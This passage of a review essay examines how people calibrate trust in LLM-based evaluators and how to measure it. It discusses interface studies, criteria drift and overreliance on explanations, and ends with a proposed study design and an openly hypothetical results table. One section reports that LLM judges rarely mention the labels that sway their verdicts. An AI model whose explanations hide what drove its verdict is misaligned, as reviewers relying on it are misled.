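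Participants also rated each display on a seven-point scale. The median rating for understanding the quality of the explanations was 6.5 with ExCritique and 5.5 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.015). The median for understanding how well the automated scores performed was 6.0 with ExCritique and 5.5 with the spreadsheet (p = 0.011). Ratings did not differ significantly for efficiency (p = 0.150), transparency (p = 0.658) or trust in the scores (p = 0.254).

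Hossain and colleagues did not adjust these results for having run five tests. Both improvements in understanding would remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but not under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 for five tests. The improvements are also in participants' ratings of their own understanding, which the researchers did not check with a quiz or other test.

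Trust ratings leaned toward ExCritique, and 16 participants are too few to rule out a real difference. It's also unclear whether the tool should have raised or lowered trust. Five participants found cases where masking the answers had left almost nothing for the contrastiveness check to assess. They should have trusted the contrastiveness score less in those cases, and perhaps trusted another score more. If those changes canceled out, a single question about trust wouldn't reveal either one.

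Hossain and colleagues expect ExCritique's advantage to grow with practice, because people spent part of the ten minutes learning the tool. That may be true, but people can also become careless with a tool they know well. Only a longer study could show which effect is stronger.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A newer study, *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026), examined decisions instead of counting problems. The researchers spent a year working with engineers who build a digital textbook. Together they designed 20 automated measures of a chatbot's replies to students, such as whether a reply is hard to read or introduces unsupported claims. A display marks each measure red or green, counts the violations in small ring charts, and underlines the passages responsible.

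Twelve engineers, four of whom had helped with the design, then compared 30 pairs of replies and chose the better one in each. They saw the measures for half the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle more than two raters, was 0.40 without the measures and 0.49 with them. Both figures are below the usual minimum of 0.67. The paper gives no confidence interval for either figure, so the increase may be due to chance.

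Higher agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better choices, either. If everyone follows a flawed measure, they can agree more while choosing worse. The hallucination measure, for example, flags any claim that the textbook passage neither supports nor contradicts, so a helpful example from outside the textbook would count as a violation. The study had no known right answers, so it can't show whether people agreed on good choices or bad ones.

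Some engineers just counted violations, which Coscia and colleagues call a fast but unreliable shortcut. When the measures were visible, the engineers leaned toward replies with fewer violations. However, the interval for this preference overlaps with the interval for their choices without the measures, so the difference is not significant by the paper's rule.

People did not always choose the way they said they did. Two engineers reported that their choices often agreed with the measures, yet both chose the reply with more violations more often when the measures were visible than when they were hidden. They may have looked only at the measures they cared about, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about any study that relies on people's accounts of their own trust.

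Trust could also fall too easily. One engineer stopped trusting several measures after disagreeing with how they worked, and another said that in their field, a single wrong example can destroy trust. Each engineer saw the measures for 30 replies. A measure that is right 95% of the time has a 79% chance of making at least one mistake in 30 replies (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79), so a person who drops a measure after its first mistake will often drop a good one.

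Ten of the twelve engineers usually looked at the measures last, often to settle a close choice. This let them form their own opinions first, like the LLM Comparator user who predicted scores before seeing them. It also made the measures unlikely to correct a confident but mistaken first impression.

### People change their criteria as they read

The studies discussed so far treat a participant's standards as fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people change their standards while grading, which they call criteria drift. Nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that writes automatic checks for a language model's outputs and keeps those that best match the user's own grades. The checks are either short programs or prompts for a judge. The outputs were lists of well-known people and other entities mentioned in 100 tweets.

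Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and changed the meaning of criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected every list that contained anything other than proper nouns. After seeing more lists, they decided it was enough for most of the entries to be proper nouns. One participant gave bad grades to outputs they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

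The same check can also suit one person but not another. EvalGen generated a program that looked for the hashtag symbol in an output. This worked for a participant who wanted the model to list "Nike" without the symbol, but not for one who wanted it to leave out any name that appeared as a hashtag. The nine participants' ratings of whether the checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

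Calibration is harder to measure when users change their criteria. Suppose a teacher rejects 20 of a model's passing verdicts because the essays have no formal conclusion, then decides halfway through that a conclusion isn't necessary. If a study used her final standard as the answer key, it would count those 20 rejections as mistakes, even though they fit the standard she was using at the time.

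Shankar and colleagues observed that people reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's output. The danger is that a user who does this will agree with the system more and more, even if it never improves.

One partial remedy is to have people grade some items twice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) did this with research ideas that people rated in two waves. Each rater's change on a control idea served to correct their later ratings:

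corrected rating = later rating − (control rating in wave 2 − control rating in wave 1)

If a rater gave the control idea a 5 in the first wave and a 6 in the second, a 7 for a new idea in the second wave would count as a 6. This adjustment assumes that a rater's standards shift equally for every item, so it would not work for the change in the rule about proper nouns, which affected only some of the lists.

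*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool meant to help people find their criteria earlier. Attune has a language model compare records in pairs and derive scoring criteria from the comparisons. Users can then edit the criteria or move a record to a different score. Eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each.

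The experts quickly trusted the derived criteria and rarely returned to them after a first check. Some tested whether the list was complete by adding their own criterion. When the tool found no records that met it, they felt reassured that nothing important was missing. But the model might have failed to detect the feature in the records.

Most of the experts also checked the tool against records they had scored themselves, usually three to eight each. Even a perfect match on eight randomly chosen records would be consistent with an error rate of up to 31%. In a separate technical test without user feedback, Attune exactly matched the expert score on a six-point scale for only 18% of 500 essays. That test counts a score one point off as wrong, but sensible criteria still don't guarantee accurate scores. Chopra and colleagues suggest that reviewing criteria may slow people down and reduce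 overreliance, but they leave measuring trust and overreliance to future work.

### Overreliance on explanations

An explanation can help a reader notice a bad verdict, but it can also make the verdict more convincing. Chopra and colleagues warn that this can happen when explanations don't reflect how a model behaves. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges rarely mention the labels that sway their verdicts, so a reader who relies on the explanation usually gets no warning. The Evalet participant who moved on when a summary seemed sensible would be easy to mislead this way.

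*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes an experiment on a similar effect in models that judge answers about images. The researchers changed only the explanations that came with the answers, so any systematic change in the verdicts could be linked to the explanations. The size of the effect varied between judges, datasets and test procedures.

The subjects were models, so the results can't show how far a persuasive explanation would sway a teacher. The same design would work with people if researchers showed everyone the same essays and verdicts but gave only some of them the judge's explanations. The results below are invented for such an experiment.

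| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | 9 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 80 |

People who see the explanations accept nine more verdicts, five of which are wrong. The number of correct decisions hardly changes, so researchers who reported only that number would miss the overreliance.

Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which scores for the quality of an explanation affected whether people believed a model's answer about an image they couldn't see. People who can't see the image have little else to judge the answer by, so only reliable scores help them.

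### How to measure calibration directly

Researchers can also test an interface against reference answers, as a study of a different task shows. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. Their interface splits each reply into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar ones. It raised agreement with the reference answers by 4.7% compared with the plain replies (p < 0.05), but people took 18 seconds longer on average. The improvement was 6.4% among people who were unsure of their answer (p < 0.01).

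The reference answers in that study were popular votes, so they represent majority taste more than truth. The participants also compared the texts themselves and had no judge to check. But the study measured whether people's decisions improved, and a study of calibrated trust could measure this for teachers who check an essay grader.

The researchers would first need an answer key. Three experienced teachers could grade a practice set until their criteria stopped changing, then grade 100 new essays independently without seeing the judge's verdicts. Essays the teachers disagreed on would need a separate analysis, because the judge can't be clearly right or wrong about them. Leaving them out would make the task easier than real grading.

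The next step is to find out what kinds of mistake the judge makes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to estimate sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails. If 80 of 100 essays deserve to pass, a judge that passes all of them is right 80% of the time but has a specificity of zero. Another judge with the same accuracy might make both kinds of mistake, and people would have to check it differently.

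Most of the wrong verdicts in the study should be the judge's own mistakes. The researchers could add a few planted faults, such as an essay whose score rose because of an invented citation while the explanation praised its argument. They should keep the overall error rate close to the judge's usual rate. If half of the verdicts were wrong, participants would soon learn to doubt everything, and the results would apply poorly to ordinary use.

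The participants should be teachers who had no part in designing the tool. The researchers could randomly assign them to four displays:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with the judge's explanation
- a plain table with all the evidence that the tool contains
- the interactive tool

Comparing the first two would show whether explanations cause overreliance. Comparing the last two would show what the interaction adds, which Hossain and colleagues tried to show with their spreadsheet.

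For each essay, a teacher would write down her own grade before seeing the judge's, then accept or reject the verdict and state the probability that it is right. The main results would be the number of correct decisions and the discrimination figure from the first example. The stated probabilities would allow a finer measure called the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

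where the outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A teacher who is 90% sure of a wrong verdict adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while one who is only 60% sure adds 0.36. The researchers could also plot the stated probabilities against the share of verdicts that were right. If a teacher's trust is well calibrated, about 70% of the verdicts to which she gives a probability of 70% will be right.

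Such a study would need many more people than the earlier ones. If the tool raises accuracy by 5 percentage points and teachers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the researchers would need about 63 teachers in each group, or roughly 250 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should choose the main measure before collecting any data and correct the others for multiple tests.

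A second session a few weeks later could test whether teachers' trust changes with the judge's performance. The researchers would make the judge worse on one topic without telling the teachers, and include some of the earlier essays to check whether the teachers' own standards had shifted. Teachers with well-calibrated trust would start to reject more verdicts on that topic and keep accepting correct verdicts on the others. Teachers who rejected more verdicts on every topic would have noticed a problem but not identified which topic it affected.
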